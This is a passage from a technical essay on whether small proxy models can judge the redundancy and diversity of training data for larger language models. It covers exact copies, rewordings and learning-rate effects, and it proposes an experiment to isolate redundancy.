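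The larger models also trained for longer on the same pool, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. At 20 tokens per parameter and 1,000 tokens per document, a pool of 100,000 documents results in about 7 repeats of each document for the smallest model and about 69 for the largest. Kazdan and colleagues find that the penalty grows faster with compute than expected from the number of repeats alone, and they attribute the difference partly to larger models' greater sensitivity to meaning. But all the repeats in this experiment were exact copies, which are duplicates regardless of a model's sensitivity to meaning, so something else, such as a greater capacity to memorise, must explain the faster growth.

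They also estimated the number of unique documents from how close each document's embedding was to its nearest neighbour's. Using this estimate, they predicted the models' losses with an average error of 0.90%, compared with 0.77% using the true number. A 300-million-parameter embedding model can therefore provide a useful measure of repetition, at least for exact copies and for target models no larger than about its own size.

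### Rewordings and translations

Exact copies are an easy case for a proxy, because a developer can find them without a model, but rewordings are harder. Kazdan and colleagues found that a page and its translation have similar gradients only in more capable models. Gradients also become better at distinguishing an altered copy from an unrelated page as training proceeds, and larger models reach a given accuracy in fewer steps. A proxy's training history may therefore matter as well as its size.

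If rewordings are duplicates for the target but not for the proxy, the proxy will overstate the diversity of any dataset that contains them. Because datasets repeat themselves in different ways, the proxy can overstate the diversity of some more than others, which can change their ranking. Consider two datasets of 100 mathematics problems each. The first has 20 distinct problems, each in five wordings. The second has 50 distinct problems, each appearing twice in the same words. Suppose two wordings of a problem have a cosine similarity of 0.1 under the proxy and 0.9 under the target, and different problems have a similarity of 0 under both.

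| Dataset | Vendi score under the proxy | Vendi score under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 problems, five wordings each | 98 | 30 |
| 50 problems, two exact copies each | 50 | 50 |

The first dataset scores far above the second when diversity is measured with the small proxy model, but well below it when measured with the larger target model. This reversal is a realistic risk with synthetic data, because people often enlarge a dataset by having a language model rewrite existing examples.

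Kazdan and colleagues embedded about 190 million web pages and measured how similar each page was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose slowly and predictably with sample size up to about a million pages, then much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that sample size. A developer who checks for redundancy on a small sample will therefore miss most of it. If a page has one near-copy in the full pool, a random 1% sample that contains the page has only a 1% chance of containing the copy.

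However, this evidence comes from gradients and embeddings, not from retraining. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise rewordings, so they used exact copies as a worst case. Similar gradients are a good reason to expect that a second wording adds little, but only to first order. Seeing a fact in several wordings might still help a model recall it in new contexts, in which case even a large model would gain more from rewordings than from copies.

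### Small and large models trained on the same varied datasets

Khaddaj and colleagues tested more generally whether changing the training data affects small and large models similarly. They trained a small and a large language model from scratch on each of ten datasets. Six came from different sources, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Markdown files. The other four were built with methods for selecting training data, one of which was reversed to pick the most harmful examples.

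The large model had 760 million parameters. According to the appendix, the small model had 80 million parameters and used 85 times less compute, but the main text gives 57 million and 175 times for the same results. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the large model's loss across the ten datasets that is explained by a linear fit to the small model's loss.

| Test data | R² |
|---|---|
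| C4 (web pages) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.65 |

With an even smaller model of about 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute than the large one, the relationship weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA but stayed strong on the other tests. Agreement on individual questions was high for most of HellaSwag but much lower for SQuAD. A small model that performs poorly may still be a usable proxy. On HellaSwag, some small models answered no better than chance, but their losses closely tracked the large model's.

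These correlations are impressive, but we can learn little about redundancy from them. The datasets differ greatly, and any model will predict ordinary web pages better after training on Wikipedia than after training on Markdown files. Even with an R² of 0.99, the scatter is a tenth of the standard deviation of the large model's losses, or 0.05 if that standard deviation is 0.5. The worst repetition in the experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues raised loss by 1 to 4%, which is 0.03 to 0.13 for a model with a loss of 3. A small model could therefore predict the effect of changing the source almost perfectly and still predict the effect of repetition unreliably.

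Khaddaj and colleagues also ran a full test of selection transfer, comparing data chosen by proxy models, by the target model itself and at random. They selected data with DsDm, which estimates how much each training text would lower the loss on a target task, using models of 125 million to 760 million parameters. They then trained the 760-million-parameter model on each selection and tested it on SQuAD and LAMBADA. Every DsDm selection did much better than random data. The benefit began to shrink when the selecting model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the target's, or roughly half the target's model size. Like LESS, however, DsDm selects for relevance and does not account for redundancy.

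### The small run's learning rate

The ranking of datasets with a small model can also depend on the learning rate. Wang and colleagues compared DCLM, the filtered web corpus, with a more strictly filtered version by training a 125-million-parameter model on each. The original version gave lower loss and better benchmark results at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at a slightly higher one.

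The team that trains the large model will normally tune the learning rate to the chosen data, so Wang and colleagues argue that a small proxy model should predict which dataset is best after tuning. They tested this with 23 datasets that differed in their mix of sources, their quality filters and the strictness of their repetition filter. For each dataset, they tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of a target model with 774 million or 1 billion parameters. They completed more than 20,000 training runs in all.

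The rank correlation between the proxy models and a target model with 774 million parameters was below 0.75 when the proxies used standard learning rates. It rose above 0.92 for all three proxies, which had 70 million to 125 million parameters, when their learning rates were below 0.0001. Wang and colleagues recommend rates of about 0.00001 to 0.000001, one or two orders of magnitude below the usual choice. The proxy's batch size and weight decay made little difference at such low rates.

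They attribute the improvement to the reduced influence of curvature. To check this, they added up the alignment between training and validation gradients over the first 2,000 training steps for each recipe. At small learning rates, the totals for the 125-million and 774-million-parameter models had a correlation above 0.98. This is encouraging evidence that gradients can agree across model sizes, but each total averages over a whole dataset and measures the dataset's relevance to the validation text rather than its diversity. Two datasets could have the same total even if one consisted of a single example repeated many times.

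For the same reason, a tiny learning rate could hide differences in redundancy. A second copy of an example is less useful than the first because training on the first has already changed the model. This effect of curvature becomes negligible if the steps are small enough and their number stays fixed. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, which both start at 0. Its loss is ½(x − 1)² on one example and ½(y − 1)² on another. The test loss is the average of the two, so it starts at 0.5. The table shows the test loss after 100 steps of gradient descent, with one example per step.

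| Learning rate | First example 100 times | Each example 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.49505 | 0.49502 |
| 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.003 |

The more diverse dataset is clearly better with the larger learning rate, but the datasets are almost indistinguishable with the smaller one, where ordinary noise between training runs would hide the difference. Real proxy runs take many more steps than this, so some of the difference would probably remain. Even so, a setting that works for comparing sources may not work for comparing levels of redundancy.

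The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't test this. Four of their recipes have "dedup" in their names, but these tighten a filter that removes documents with too many repeated lines or phrases and does not compare one document with another. The researchers also leave training with several passes over the data as an open problem.

### An experiment that isolates redundancy

Most of these designs change the source or quality of the data along with its redundancy. Jung and colleagues partly avoided this in their test of G-Vendi by having one model write all the data, but subsets of similar examples can still differ from diverse ones in topic and difficulty. Chudnovsky and colleagues best isolated the effect of redundancy, but only for exact copies.

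To study rewordings in the same way, a researcher could start with 10,000 mathematics problems and have one language model write 20 versions of each, with the same answer format and similar length. Three training sets of 10,000 examples would then differ only in redundancy:

| Training set | Problems | Wordings of each | Copies of each wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded | 500 | 20 | 1 |
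| Copied | 500 | 1 | 20 |

The distinct set should also use the rewritten versions, so that the sets don't differ in style. The researcher should draw the 500 problems at random and repeat the experiment with several draws, so that a few unusually useful problems don't determine the result. If the experiment used translations, all three sets would need the same mix of languages.

The next step is to train models of several sizes from one family on each set, with the learning rate tuned separately for each set and size. Let L_D, L_R and L_C be a model's losses on new problems after training on the distinct, reworded and copied sets. The quantity of interest is

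r = (L_R − L_D) / (L_C − L_D).

An r of 0 means a new wording is as useful to the model as a new problem, and an r of 1 means it is no more useful than an exact copy. A rise in r from, say, 0.2 in a small model to 0.8 in a large one would confirm that rewordings become more like duplicates as models grow.

The measurement works only if copying does clear harm. If L_C − L_D is 0.1 and repeated runs vary by about 0.01, three runs per set give r a standard error of at most about 0.08. If the gap is only 0.02, the standard error can reach 0.4, which is too large to be useful. Muennighoff and colleagues' result suggests that four or five copies may be too few to do clear harm, at least in pretraining. The experiment should also vary the number of copies, because the most damaging number changes with model size.

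To test a proxy, the researcher would repeat this for several kinds of rewording, such as light paraphrases, new names and numbers, translations, and solutions by a different method. For each kind, they would compute one similarity from the small model's gradients and another from the large model's, then check which set of similarities better predicts the large model's r. If the small model's similarities predict it equally well, the proxy is good enough for this purpose, even if the small model's own r is quite different.

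Fine-tuning makes the experiment practical. Combining three sets, three draws and three learning rates gives 27 runs for each kind of rewording. Those runs would take just over a day on one machine at the speed of Yang, Nan and colleagues' runs on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.
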